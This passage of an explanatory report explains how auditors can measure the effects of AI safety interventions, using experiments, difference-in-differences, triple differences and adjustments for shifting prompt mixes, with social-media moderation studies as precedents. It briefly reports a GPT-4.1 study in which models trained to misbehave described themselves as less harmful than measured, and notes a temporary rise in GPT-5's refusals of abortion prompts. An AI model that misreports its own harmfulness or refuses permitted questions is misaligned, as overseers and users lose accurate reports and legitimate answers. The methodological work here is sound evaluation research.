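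The guidelines treat randomized trials as the gold standard. Where a trial isn't feasible, they recommend using the strongest available alternative, such as difference-in-differences, and discussing its assumptions explicitly. They were written for trials that give some people access to AI and measure their performance, so they apply more directly to a holdout of users than to an ablation.

Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, are more wary of relying on experiments alone. They include academics and data scientists from companies such as Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agree that experiments are the gold standard for learning how real users respond to something new, but think organizations overuse them when a decision calls for several kinds of evidence. They propose an "evidence ladder" that uses offline and simulated tests to screen ideas, live experiments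 to test the promising ones, and long-running holdouts to measure cumulative effects, though many decisions don't need every step. The researchers disagreed about whether simulated evidence could ever replace live experiments.

Chou and colleagues also describe ways to combine evidence. In prediction-powered inference, a researcher applies a model's predictions to a large sample and uses a smaller sample of measured outcomes to correct for errors in those predictions. A safety team could have an automated grader label every response in a holdout experiment, have people check a random subset, and adjust the estimated effect. Observational data can also help a developer apply an old result to new circumstances. If coding questions become more common after an experiment, the developer can give the experiment's coding questions more weight. But if the experiment contained no coding questions,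 reweighting cannot recover the filter's effect on them.

### Where experiments fall short

Outsiders can rarely run these experiments. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare models' dangerous abilities with their willingness to use them, but couldn't get versions without safety measures, so they estimated the models' abilities from chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They argue that companies should publish results from before and after adding safety measures, and give government agencies access to the unprotected models.

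Withholding protection is also ethically difficult, because a developer that turns off a suicide safeguard for some users exposes them to harm it could have prevented. The guidelines call for ethics review, informed consent and stopping rules set in advance, but users who know that a safeguard is off may behave differently. A region-by-region rollout at least makes the lack of protection temporary.

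For an output filter, the developer can avoid the problem by leaving the filter on for everyone and saving the responses it blocks. The harm rate without the filter is the share of all the model's responses, blocked or not, that are harmful. This resembles what Chou and colleagues call shadow evaluation, in which a developer runs two systems on the same live inputs and shows users the output of only one. This approach protects every user, but it doesn't capture how users would have reacted to an unfiltered response.

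An ablation on a small model harms no users, but its result may not hold for a large one. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) covers three sizes of GPT-4.1 that researchers trained to misbehave and then retrained to behave well. The retraining worked better on the full-size model than on the mini and nano versions. The smaller models described themselves as less harmful afterwards, but their measured harmfulness remained higher.

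Finally, nobody can randomize a measure after everyone has received it. A developer that kept the old checkpoint and data could still train a version without the measure and run it on saved prompts, but it couldn't put last year's users in a holdout. Turning the measure off for some of today's users would give its effect on today's model, which may be quite different from its effect at release, as it was for the confirmation policy described earlier.

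### Using an experiment to check an observational estimate

Researchers can use even one experiment to check whether an observational method works in a particular setting. LaLonde (1986) introduced this kind of check in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, using a US job program that had assigned applicants at random. The program raised the annual earnings of women receiving welfare by $851. LaLonde then replaced the randomized control group with women from national surveys and applied the methods economists used when they had no experiment.

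Difference-in-differences overestimated the gain. With eight different comparison groups, it gave estimates between $2,126 and $3,578, while the same method gave $833 with the real control group. The error came from the comparison groups, which were drawn from surveys. Their earnings rose by between $233 and $1,684 from 1975 to 1979, while the real control group's rose by $2,942. Many applicants had joined after an unusually bad spell and would have partly recovered anyway. A developer that adds a safeguard after one unusually bad release could overestimate its effect for the same reason.

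For men, the experimental estimate was a gain of $886, while difference-in-differences estimates ranged from −$1,637 to $1,714. Checking whether the groups looked alike before the program didn't reliably identify the bad estimates. One comparison group of women from the surveys closely matched the trainees in background and earlier earnings, but using it produced an estimate about $2,100 too high.

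Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, revisited the data with newer methods that adjust for differences in people's backgrounds and past earnings. They concluded that such methods can sometimes reproduce an experiment's results. In one widely used version of the men's data, many estimates came close to the experimental figure. But the methods also produced large negative "effects" on earnings from before the program, which the program couldn't have affected. The agreement on later earnings was therefore weak evidence that the methods had removed the bias.

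The same check would work for the invented developers A and B. Difference-in-differences predicted that A's harmful-output rate would have been 10% without the intervention. Suppose A had also kept a random holdout without the intervention, and 9% of the holdout's responses were harmful. The experimental effect would be $7-9=-2$ points instead of −3. A's rate would have fallen by 3 points without the intervention, while B's fell by 2, so the parallel trends assumption was wrong by 1 point. For a fair test, the holdout's responses must come from the same period and population as A's other responses and be graded the same way. The analyst should also choose the comparison group before seeing the holdout's result, because with enough candidates, one will probably match the holdout by chance.

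## The case for difference-in-differences on separate samples

Auditors, regulators and historians often have neither the old model to rerun prompts on nor the power to withhold the intervention for an experiment. They may have only one collection of responses from before the intervention and a different collection from after it. They can still use difference-in-differences if they have similar collections for a comparison group.

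Researchers cannot fill gaps in the earlier collection now. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers cannot find out how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then. Even a saved copy of the model might not help, because developers add filters, sometimes change the system prompt without announcing it, and let the chatbot remember facts about each user.

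Metaxa and Engler want researchers to put the same questions to many models every day or week and keep the answers. Their system, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, AI Watchman recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals of prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate was back to normal a week later. An auditor whose only "before" sample came from that week would have had an unusually high baseline. Monitoring like this will give future auditors a panel of prompts, but it can't recover answers from before it began.

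Separate samples of real conversations also have some advantages over replay. They show what users received after every filter had acted, and they reflect any change in users' behavior. The auditor doesn't need access to the model, and nobody has to go without protection to form a control group.

### Four averages in one regression

The simplest way to compute the estimate is to take the harmful-output rate in each of the four samples and subtract, as in the example of developers A and B. A regression gives the same answer. Pool all the responses, let $Y_i$ equal 1 if response $i$ is harmful, and fit by least squares

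$$Y_i=\alpha+\beta D_i+\gamma T_i+\tau\,(D_i\times T_i)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $D_i=1$ for A's responses, $T_i=1$ for responses from the later period, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. The product $D_i\times T_i$ equals 1 only for A's later responses, the ones the intervention could have affected. Its coefficient, $\tau$, is the difference-in-differences estimate.

| Sample | What the regression fits | Rate |
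|---|---|---|
| B before | $\alpha$ | 10% |
| B after | $\alpha+\gamma$ | 8% |
| A before | $\alpha+\beta$ | 12% |
| A after | $\alpha+\beta+\gamma+\tau$ | 7% |

$\alpha$ is 10%, $\beta$ (the standing gap between A and B) is 2 points, $\gamma$ (B's change) is −2 points, and $\tau$ is −3 points.

No prompt has to appear twice because the average of a set of differences equals the difference between two averages:

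$$E[Y_1-Y_0\mid D=1]=E[Y_1\mid D=1]-E[Y_0\mid D=1].$$

The left side seems to require an old and a new response to each prompt. The right side requires only an average from each period, and the two averages can come from different random samples. *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2026) describes such a dataset as containing an outcome, a group, a period and some background characteristics for each observation. The dataset needs no column linking observations across the two periods.

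Both samples have to represent the same population of prompts, or the auditor has to adjust for the difference. Sant'Anna and Zhao (2018) show in *Doubly Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* that adjusting by adding each prompt's topic or language to the regression also assumes that the intervention has the same effect on every kind of prompt and that no kind of prompt has its own trend. If either assumption is false, $\tau$ is generally no longer the effect on the treated.

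### What following the same prompts would add

Separate samples usually cost some precision. If the responses are independent, the variance of the estimate is the sum of the variances of the four rates:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau)=\sum_{d,t}\frac{p_{dt}(1-p_{dt})}{n_{dt}},$$

where $p_{dt}$ is the harmful-output rate and $n_{dt}$ the number of responses for developer $d$ in period $t$. With 2,000 responses in each of the four samples, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to −0.5. This counts only the noise from sampling responses. It leaves out the more serious uncertainty that comes from having just two developers.

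If each developer's old and new releases had answered the same 2,000 prompts, and the correlation between the two results for a prompt was 0.5, pairing would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points. An auditor with separate samples would need about 3,900 responses in each to get the same standard error.

Sant'Anna and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, a panel always allows an estimate at least as precise as separate samples. Their comparison somewhat favors panels, since each item in the panel supplies two outcomes and each item in the separate samples only one. With equal numbers of responses, the panel has an advantage only if an item's two outcomes are positively correlated, which they normally are.

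They also show that the loss of precision grows as the sizes of the earlier and later samples diverge. This is a problem for auditors who work from an archive. If only 500 of A's old responses survive, that sample alone contributes a standard error of 1.45 points, so the margin of error is at least 2.8 points however many new responses the auditor collects.

### Choosing a comparison group

Comparing developer A with another developer, B, accounts for industry-wide changes but leaves A's other changes in the estimate. B may also have copied part of the intervention.

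An auditor can do without a competitor by comparing types of harm within one release. If A trained its new model to respond better to users at risk of suicide, the auditor could use responses about fraud as the comparison. Both sets of responses come from the same model in the same weeks, so a general improvement in the model's judgment would affect both. If it affected them equally, subtracting one change from the other would remove it. This addresses part of the bundling problem that a comparison between developers leaves in place.

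But an intervention may affect harms that it didn't target. In *SEDATE* (2026), researchers intervened on neurons that language models use across several languages. Unsafe outputs fell in all seven languages they tested, by 40 percentage points for one model in English and by up to 15 points for another in Japanese. An auditor who used Japanese as the untreated comparison for English would have subtracted part of the real effect. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose neurons that the languages shared. The effects of ordinary safety training may spread less, but the experiments on emergent misalignment described earlier show that even narrow training can change behavior widely. A developer can look for such effects with the method of Pope and colleagues. They applied it to techniques such as unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, and found unexpected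 changes as well as intended ones. An outsider without both versions of the model can't run that check.

A staged launch can provide a better comparison. If a developer turns on a filter in one country before another, the auditor can compare users of the same model, on the same type of harm, in the same weeks.

### The tool that reached Australia late

In 2023, the petition website Change.org launched an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October, eleven weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects.

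They compared 237,020 petitions from the 65 weeks before anyone had the tool with 42,111 from the eleven weeks when writers in the other three countries had it and Australians did not. They left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. Following individual writers was impractical, since only 6.38% of users in the data wrote more than one petition. With several countries and many weeks, the regression becomes

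$$Y_{ct}=\alpha_c+\lambda_t+\beta\,\text{Treated}_{ct}+\varepsilon_{ct},$$

where $Y_{ct}$ is the outcome for country $c$ in week $t$, such as median petition length. Each country has its own level $\alpha_c$, each week has a shift $\lambda_t$ common to all countries, and $\text{Treated}_{ct}$ equals 1 where the tool was available. The coefficient $\beta$ plays the part that $\tau$ played above.

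Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words longer, a 49% increase, and made petitions 23% more similar to one another. It didn't make them more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to 1.3, so the tool could have lowered that share somewhat or raised it slightly. These are the effects of offering the tool, which writers used for just over half of the petitions.

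Corpus and colleagues used Australia alone as the comparison group in their main analysis. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends differed too much from those of the treated countries. To check whether the tool had attracted a different kind of writer, the researchers looked at the number of people writing petitions, which stayed within its expected range. They also looked at 4,611 people in the treated countries who had written at least two petitions. Second petitions were 39% longer than first ones if the tool had arrived in between, but only 6% or 7% longer if the writer had the tool both times or neither time. The change in length among these repeat writers was therefore much the same as in the separate samples.

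The main weakness is having only one comparison country. Anything peculiar to Australia in those eleven weeks would appear in the estimate as an effect of the tool. An evaluation of a safety filter with a staggered launch would have the same weakness if the developer withheld the filter from only one region. Users in different regions may also differ in language and in the laws that apply to them.

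### When everyone gets the new version at once

Developers often launch a model everywhere on the same day. Tribbia (2026) objects in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* that difference-in-differences then has no unexposed users for comparison. The launch also coincides with advertising and press coverage, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable.

Tribbia compares users of the same version who do different things with it. A new model might improve a lot at coding but only a little at fiction, so programmers would see a larger improvement than novelists.

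1. Record how each user divides their time between tasks before the new version arrives. Let $w_{ic}$ be the share that user $i$ spends on task $c$.
2. Have people rate the quality of each version $v$ on each task, and call the rating $q_{cv}$.
3. Compute the quality that each user experiences, $Q_{iv}=\sum_c w_{ic}\,q_{cv}$, and subtract the average for all users of that version.
4. Test whether users with higher experienced quality use the product more, allowing for the version, the week and the users' earlier habits.

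Suppose the new version scores 4.41 on coding and 3.77 on creative writing, and these are the only tasks. The average quality is then 4.28 for a user who spends 80% of their time on coding and 3.90 for one who spends 20%. Advertising for the launch reaches both users, so it cancels out if it affects them equally. The comparison uses each user's earlier shares of time because users may move toward tasks that the new model does well.

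Tribbia tested the method on simulated data covering 100,000 users, where the true effect was known. The method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect on how many days people used the product, and about 102% after a correction for noise in the task shares. It recovered only 62% when the task shares updated as users changed their habits. For session length, the noise correction gave an estimate of 0.459, which was too high because the true value was 0.400.

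These results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, since Tribbia generated the data to fit them. The critical assumption, which real users might not meet, is that programmers and novelists would otherwise have had similar trends in their use of the product, after allowing for their earlier habits.

Measuring harm this way would be harder than measuring engagement. Someone who often talks to a chatbot about suicide will receive more harmful responses on that subject than someone who uses it for spreadsheets, however good the model is. An auditor would therefore have to use difference-in-differences again, comparing changes over time between users with more and less exposure to the safeguard and assuming parallel trends.

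### Triple differences

An auditor with data on both another developer and an untargeted harm can combine the two comparisons in a method called *triple differences*. In a new invented example, developer A trains its model to avoid one type of harm and developer B does not. Their harmful-output rates change as follows.

| | Targeted harm | Untargeted harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | −6 points | −2 points | −4 points |
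| Developer B | −1 point | 0 points | −1 point |
| A minus B | −5 points | −2 points | −3 points |

Comparing the developers on the targeted harm alone gives −5 points. But A also improved by 2 points more than B on a harm that the intervention didn't target, which suggests that A's new model was safer for other reasons. Comparing the two harms within A gives −4, but at B the targeted harm also fell by 1 point more than the untargeted one. Triple differences makes both corrections:

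$$[(-6)-(-2)]-[(-1)-0]=-3\text{ points}.$$

The assumption behind this is weaker than parallel trends between A and B. Let $\delta$ be the change that would have happened without the intervention. Triple differences requires that

$$\delta_{A,\text{targeted}}-\delta_{A,\text{untargeted}}=\delta_{B,\text{targeted}}-\delta_{B,\text{untargeted}}.$$

A may improve faster than B, and targeted harms may fall faster than untargeted ones, as long as the gap between the two harms would have changed by the same amount at both developers without the intervention. In the example, A's targeted harm would have fallen by 3 points anyway, which is the 2-point fall in its untargeted harm plus the 1 point by which targeted harm fell more than untargeted harm at B. *The Triple Difference Estimator* explains that two separate parallel-trends assumptions are unnecessary because, if the two difference-in-differences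 estimates are equally biased, subtracting one from the other removes the bias.

*Semiparametric Triple Difference Estimators* (Akbari, Kiyavash and Ghassami, 2025) states a version of this condition for separate samples and shows that the method can work even if the mix of prompts changes. Every kind of prompt in A's later targeted sample must then also appear in the other seven samples. Using eight samples instead of four adds noise. If the samples are all the same size and have similar rates, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large as for ordinary difference-in-differences.

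With two periods and no adjustment for background characteristics, the auditor can subtract one difference-in-differences estimate from the other. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, show that this is generally wrong when the comparison has to adjust for a characteristic such as language. The estimate for targeted harm might average over mostly English prompts and the one for untargeted harm over mostly Spanish prompts, so their biases would no longer cancel. Both estimates have to average over the mix of languages found among A's targeted prompts.

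The larger problem is safety training that generalizes. If the training also reduces the untargeted harm, then

$$\text{estimate}=\text{effect on targeted harm}-\text{effect on untargeted harm}.$$

If the intervention caused 1 of the 2 points by which A's untargeted harm fell, its true effect on the targeted harm is −4 points, but triple differences still gives −3. If the training reduced both harms equally, the estimate would be zero, so a broad improvement in safety could look like a complete failure. Triple differences suits a narrow output filter, which doesn't change responses on other subjects, much better than it suits a change to training.

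The result can also depend heavily on whether the auditor measures changes in points or in proportions. Suppose A's targeted harm fell from 12% to 6% and its untargeted harm from 4% to 2%, while B's targeted harm fell from 10% to 9% and its untargeted harm stayed at 4%. The changes in points are the same as in the table, so the estimate is still −3 points. In proportions, both of A's rates halved, while B's targeted rate fell by a tenth relative to its untargeted one. If trends are parallel in proportions, A's targeted harm would have fallen to $12\times0.5\times0.9=5.4\%$ without the intervention. The actual rate was 6%, so the intervention apparently made the targeted harm slightly more common. Auditors should expect to face this choice, because developers tend to work on their worst problems, and targeted harms therefore often start at much higher rates than untargeted ones.

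### Bans and laws on social media

No published study of this kind has examined a safety intervention across AI releases. The closest precedents are studies of hate speech on social media, in which researchers compare posts from before and after a platform or government changed its rules on a known date.

Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, in *You can't stay here*, used more than 100 million posts and comments to study Reddit's 2015 ban of several abusive forums. *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens* (2021) describes the ban as a success that didn't push the problem elsewhere on Reddit. But many of the worst users left the site, and those who stayed used less hateful language. Both changes reduce hate on the platform, but only the second is a change in users' behavior. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*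 (2024) follows nearly 34,000 users for seven months before and seven months after a later wave of Reddit bans.

Departures are harder to rule out in *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023). This difference-in-differences study of the social network Parler used 24.16 million posts from before a rule change and 9.69 million from after, and found significant falls in toxicity, insults and threats. But Parler introduced the new rules as it came back online after a shutdown, and the users who returned may have differed from those who were there before.

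Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) allows a more direct check on separate samples. The law, passed in 2017 and in effect since January 2018, requires large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, collected about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion by followers of far-right parties in Germany and Austria, and used software to score how hateful each tweet was. These are the average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Austrian group includes some users from elsewhere outside Germany.

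| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Austria | 0.40 | 0.43 | +0.03 |

The four averages give an estimate of −0.06. Andres and Slivko's main regression, which allows each user their own level and adds controls such as the month and the age of the account, gives −0.02. For their other five measures of hatefulness, the simple estimate is two to four times as large as the regression's. The most likely reason is that the mix of people tweeting changed differently in the two countries, although the other controls may explain part of the gap. An auditor with only separate samples could not have followed the same users, and might have reported an effect three times too large.

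*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) studied the same law by comparing more and less toxic users within Germany. The toxicity of tweets about refugees fell by 19% among users who were in the most toxic quarter before the law, and by about 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD. The smaller figure is probably more trustworthy, because people selected for unusually toxic tweets in one period tend to be less extreme in the next, even if nothing else changes.

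They also used triple differences to study web traffic, comparing platforms covered by the law with similar uncovered platforms, in Germany and in other countries. They estimated that the law raised the number of users of the covered platforms by 8.1%. If some of those users came from the uncovered platforms, the estimate is too high, because each person who switched adds to one side of the comparison and subtracts from the other.

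The two NetzDG studies disagree on whether the law affected tweets on subjects other than refugees. Andres and Slivko found no effect when they included all of their users' tweets, while Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that toxicity fell about as much on other subjects as it did in tweets about refugees. Tweets on other subjects would be a good comparison group for measuring the law's effect on tweets about refugees if Andres and Slivko are right, but the comparison would hide most of the effect if Jiménez Durán and colleagues are.

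## What happens when the prompts change between periods

The mix of prompts that people send to a chatbot rarely stays the same for long. Users find new uses for it, attackers share new techniques, and developers replace their old test sets. Statisticians call such a shift a *composition change*. Difference-in-differences does not in general subtract out a composition change, even if it is the same at both developers.

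### A shift that both developers share

In this invented example, developers A and B each receive two kinds of prompt: direct requests for harmful content, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Developer A adds a safety intervention between the two periods.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-output rate, direct requests | 2% | 1% | 4% | 4% |
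| Harmful-output rate, jailbreaks | 30% | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Jailbreaks as a share of the sample | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall harmful-output rate | 7.6% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.6% |

A's model improved on both kinds of prompt, but its overall rate rose because jailbreaks became three times as common. The raw estimate from the four overall rates is

$$(12.4-7.6)-(28.6-11.2)=-12.6\text{ points}.$$

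Suppose that without the intervention, A's rate on each kind of prompt would have changed by as much as B's did. The effect is then $(1-2)-(4-4)=-1$ point on direct requests and $(20-30)-(45-40)=-15$ points on jailbreaks. A's later sample is 40% direct requests and 60% jailbreaks, so the true effect on the prompts that A's new release received is

$$0.4\times(-1)+0.6\times(-15)=-9.4\text{ points}.$$

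The raw estimate overstates the benefit by 3.2 points, or about a third. The error comes from the jailbreak penalty, meaning how much more often a jailbreak produces a harmful output than a direct request does. In the earlier period the penalty was $30-2=28$ points at A and $40-4=36$ points at B. Raising the share of jailbreaks by 40 percentage points therefore adds 11.2 points to A's overall rate and 14.4 to B's:

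$$0.4\times28-0.4\times36=-3.2\text{ points}.$$

B's model was more vulnerable to jailbreaks from the start, so the same shift in prompts increased its rate of harmful outputs more than A's. The difference-in-differences estimate wrongly includes that difference in the effect of A's intervention. If A's model had been the more vulnerable one, the error would have made the intervention look less effective than it was.

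Adding an indicator for jailbreaks to the regression leaves the estimate at −12.6. The regression fits a single jailbreak penalty, $\theta$, to all four samples, and corrects the raw estimate by $\theta$ times the difference-in-differences in the jailbreak shares. Both shares rose by 40 points, so the correction is zero whatever the value of $\theta$.

The error can be worse when only one developer's mix changes. Suppose A switches to a harder test set with 60% jailbreaks, while B's sample still has 20%. A's rate rises by 4.8 points and B's rises by 1 point to 12.2%, so the estimate is $4.8-1.0=+3.8$ points. The intervention appears to have made A's model more dangerous, even though it made the model safer on every kind of prompt.

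### Comparing like with like

Sant'Anna and Xu use Hong's 2013 study of how Napster, an early music-sharing service, affected recorded music sales to illustrate the problem. Hong used US household surveys from 1996 to 2002, while the population of internet users was changing fast. Early users tended to be younger, richer and better educated. Later users were more varied, and more of them were unwilling to pay much for music. This change alone would have lowered average music spending per internet user, so an analyst who ignored it would attribute too much of the fall to Napster.

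Hong dealt with this by matching similar households. Sant'Anna and Xu propose a method that needs what they consider a weaker assumption and doesn't require a stable mix, $(D,X)\perp T$. That requirement applies to each developer separately, so a stable mix across the whole industry isn't enough to meet it. If people who write jailbreaks move from developer A to developer B, both developers' mixes change even though the industry's mix stays the same.

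In place of ordinary parallel trends, Sant'Anna and Xu assume *conditional parallel trends*. For every kind of prompt $x$,

$$E[Y_1(0)\mid D=1,T=1,X=x]-E[Y_0(0)\mid D=1,T=0,X=x]$$
$$=E[Y_1(0)\mid D=0,T=1,X=x]-E[Y_0(0)\mid D=0,T=0,X=x].$$

Different kinds of prompt may have different trends. In the example, B's rate didn't change on direct requests and rose by 5 points on jailbreaks, and we assume that A's rates would have done the same without the intervention. We also assume no anticipation within each kind of prompt, and overlap, which means that every kind of prompt in A's later sample also appears in A's earlier sample and in both of B's samples.

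An auditor can then compute the effect in two ways. *Outcome regression* predicts what A's rate would have been on each kind of prompt. Let $m_{d,t}(x)$ be the harmful-output rate for developer $d$ in period $t$ on prompts of kind $x$, with $d=1$ for A. The predicted rate on prompts of kind $x$ is B's change plus A's earlier rate,

$$c(x)=[m_{0,1}(x)-m_{0,0}(x)]+m_{1,0}(x),$$

and the estimate is the average gap between A's later outcomes and this prediction:

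$$\tau_{\text{or}}=E[Y-c(X)\mid D=1,T=1].$$

For direct requests the predicted rate is $2+4-4=2\%$, and for jailbreaks it is $30+45-40=35\%$. Averaging these rates over A's later mix gives a counterfactual rate of 21.8%. A's actual rate was 12.4%, 9.4 points lower.

*Weighting* makes the other three samples resemble A's later one. Let $p(d,t,x)$ be the probability that a prompt of kind $x$, drawn from the pooled data, comes from developer $d$ in period $t$. The estimate is

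$$\tau_{\text{ipw}}=E[(w_{1,1}-w_{1,0}-w_{0,1}+w_{0,0})\,Y],$$

$$w_{d,t}\propto \mathbf{1}\{D=d,T=t\}\,\frac{p(1,1,X)}{p(d,t,X)},$$

with each set of weights scaled to average 1. If the four samples are the same size, each earlier jailbreak counts as three responses and each earlier direct request as half of one. The reweighted earlier rates are 18.8% for A and 25.6% for B, and $(12.4-18.8)-(28.6-25.6)$ is again −9.4.

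With only two kinds of prompt, both calculations are exact. Real prompts also differ in topic, language and length, and an auditor can't measure a separate rate for every combination. The auditor has to model either the rates or the sample membership, and could get the model wrong. Sant'Anna and Xu therefore combine the two:

$$\tau_{\text{dr}}=\tau_{\text{or}}-R_{1,0}-R_{0,1}+R_{0,0},$$

$$R_{d,t}=E[w_{d,t}\,(Y-m_{d,t}(X))].$$

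Each $R$ is the average error of the outcome model in one sample, after reweighting. The combination is *doubly robust*, meaning it gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. Suppose the auditor's model leaves out the kind of prompt and predicts that 7.6% of A's earlier responses are harmful. Outcome regression then gives +1.8 points, which has the wrong sign. But A's reweighted earlier rate is 18.8%, so $R_{1,0}$ is 11.2 points, and subtracting it restores the estimate of −9.4.

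Auditors who fit the two models with flexible machine learning can expect both to be slightly wrong. Sant'Anna and Xu show that the resulting error in the estimate is then roughly proportional to the product of the two models' errors, so one very accurate model can make up for a mediocre one.

### What the older method gets wrong

Sant'Anna and Zhao's earlier estimator is also doubly robust, but it assumes a stable mix. It averages the effect over all of A's prompts, from both periods. Sant'Anna and Xu's first proposition gives the resulting bias. With $\tau(x)$ for the effect on prompts of kind $x$,

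$$\text{bias}=E[\tau(X)\mid D=1]-E[\tau(X)\mid D=1,T=1].$$

If A's two samples are the same size, 40% of the pooled prompts are jailbreaks. The older estimator returns $0.6\times(-1)+0.4\times(-15)=-6.6$ points, which understates the benefit by 2.8 points. Its estimate also depends on how much of the archive survives. It would be −8.0 points with three times as many new responses as old ones, and −5.2 with three times as many old responses as new ones.

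A composition change doesn't always cause this bias. If the intervention had lowered the rate by the same amount on direct requests and jailbreaks, the average effect would be the same for any mix of the two.

Sant'Anna and Xu tested the estimators on 5,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, in which the composition changed and the true effect was 4.31. These are the results for one version of each doubly robust estimator and for two regressions.

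| Method | Average error | How often the 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with simple controls | −10.4 | 12.1% |
| Regression with squared and interacted controls | −11.2 | 4.5% |
| Sant'Anna and Zhao | +4.4 | 0.9% |
| Sant'Anna and Xu | −0.01 | 94.9% |

Both regressions got the sign of the effect wrong on average, and adding more controls made the error worse.

The new estimator is less precise than the old one when the mix is in fact stable, because it can't use the earlier prompts to learn about the mix. The second proposition gives the loss as an increase in the variance of the estimate, before dividing by the total number of responses:

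$$\frac{1-E[T]}{E[D]\,E[T]}\,\text{Var}[\tau(X)\mid D=1].$$

The loss grows with the share of data from the earlier period, the share from the comparison group, and how much the effect varies between kinds of prompt. For harmful outputs, the loss can be tiny. If 40% of prompts had been jailbreaks in all four samples, with the same rates as in the example, the variance would have increased by only about 0.6%. Most of the noise comes from whether individual responses turn out harmful, which affects both estimators.

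Adjusting for a real change in the prompt mix makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 responses in each sample, the standard error is 1.6 points for the raw estimate and 2.3 for the adjusted one, because the adjustment raises the weight on each developer's 400 earlier jailbreaks to 60%, the share of jailbreaks in the later mix. The adjusted 95% interval runs from about −14.0 to −4.8. The raw interval is narrower, from −15.6 to −9.6, but it excludes the true effect of −9.4. An auditor with a large archive could reduce the standard error by grading more of the jailbreaks in it.

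To check whether a composition change matters, Sant'Anna and Xu propose a test in the style of the economist Jerry Hausman, who compared an estimator that is always valid with a more precise one that needs an extra assumption. The test statistic is

$$\mathcal{T}=\frac{n\,(\hat\tau_{\text{dr}}-\hat\tau_{\text{sz}})^2}{\hat V},$$

where $\hat\tau_{\text{sz}}$ is Sant'Anna and Zhao's estimate, $n$ is the total number of responses and $\hat V/n$ is the estimated variance of the gap between the two estimates. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example the statistic would be about 12 with 2,000 responses in each sample, but only about 1.2 with 200, so a small audit would usually miss a bias of 2.8 points. The test also can't detect a change in a feature that the auditor never recorded.

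Sant'Anna and Xu warn against using the test to choose between the estimators, because doing so can make the usual significance levels badly wrong. An auditor with reason to expect a change should use the robust estimator from the start. When Sant'Anna and Xu reanalyzed a study of tariff cuts and corruption in trade between South Africa and Mozambique, the test showed no significant sign of a problem, and their estimates were close to the original ones.

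### Choosing what to adjust for

The features used for adjustment can also cause problems. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (Karim and Webb, 2026) points out that standard methods implicitly assume that a feature has the same effect on untreated outcomes in every group and period. The jailbreak penalty violates this assumption because it differs between A and B and rises at B from 36 to 41 points. Conditional parallel trends can still hold, provided A's penalty would also have risen by 5 points, from 28 to 33, without the intervention.

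Karim and Webb also propose a weaker assumption, *integrated parallel trends*, which allows errors on different kinds of prompt to cancel. Suppose that without the intervention, A's rate would have risen by 1.5 points more than B's on direct requests and by 1 point less on jailbreaks. Conditional parallel trends fails for both, but the errors, weighted by A's later mix of prompts, average $0.4\times1.5-0.6\times1=0$. An auditor would need some luck for the errors to cancel, though Karim and Webb argue that this is more plausible than parallel trends holding at every value of every feature. Of the seven estimators they compare, only their own and a flexible regression allow for changes in composition, and the regression also assumes that the intervention has the same effect on every kind of prompt.

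They also summarize a 2024 warning by Caetano and Callaway about features that change over time. A regression with a fixed level for each group removes that level from the features as well as the outcomes. An auditor who intends to compare developers with similar shares of jailbreaks would therefore be comparing developers whose shares changed by similar amounts, and would treat a rise from 20% to 60% as equivalent to a rise from 50% to 90%.

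Caetano and Callaway also advise researchers to leave out any feature that the treatment itself affects. For language models, that could include the kind of prompt. Suppose A's new model refuses more direct requests, and users respond by rewriting them as jailbreaks. If this caused the whole rise in jailbreaks at A, while B's mix stayed the same, the raw estimate would again be +3.8 points, but here it would correctly measure how the intervention changed the rate of harmful outputs in A's traffic. The adjusted estimate of −9.4 points would instead measure how the intervention changed the model's responses to a given set of prompts. An auditor needs to know why the mix changed before deciding which estimate to report.

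The usual advice is to adjust for features measured before the treatment, but Karim and Webb note that repeated cross-sections often lack them. A prompt first collected after the release has no earlier measurements, although the auditor might be able to use facts about the user's account from before the release.

### Attacks with no earlier counterpart

Reweighting can make rare prompts count for more, but it can't supply prompts that are missing. The overlap condition requires, for some positive number $\varepsilon$ and for each of the other three samples,

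$$P(D=d,T=t\mid X=x)\ge\varepsilon.$$

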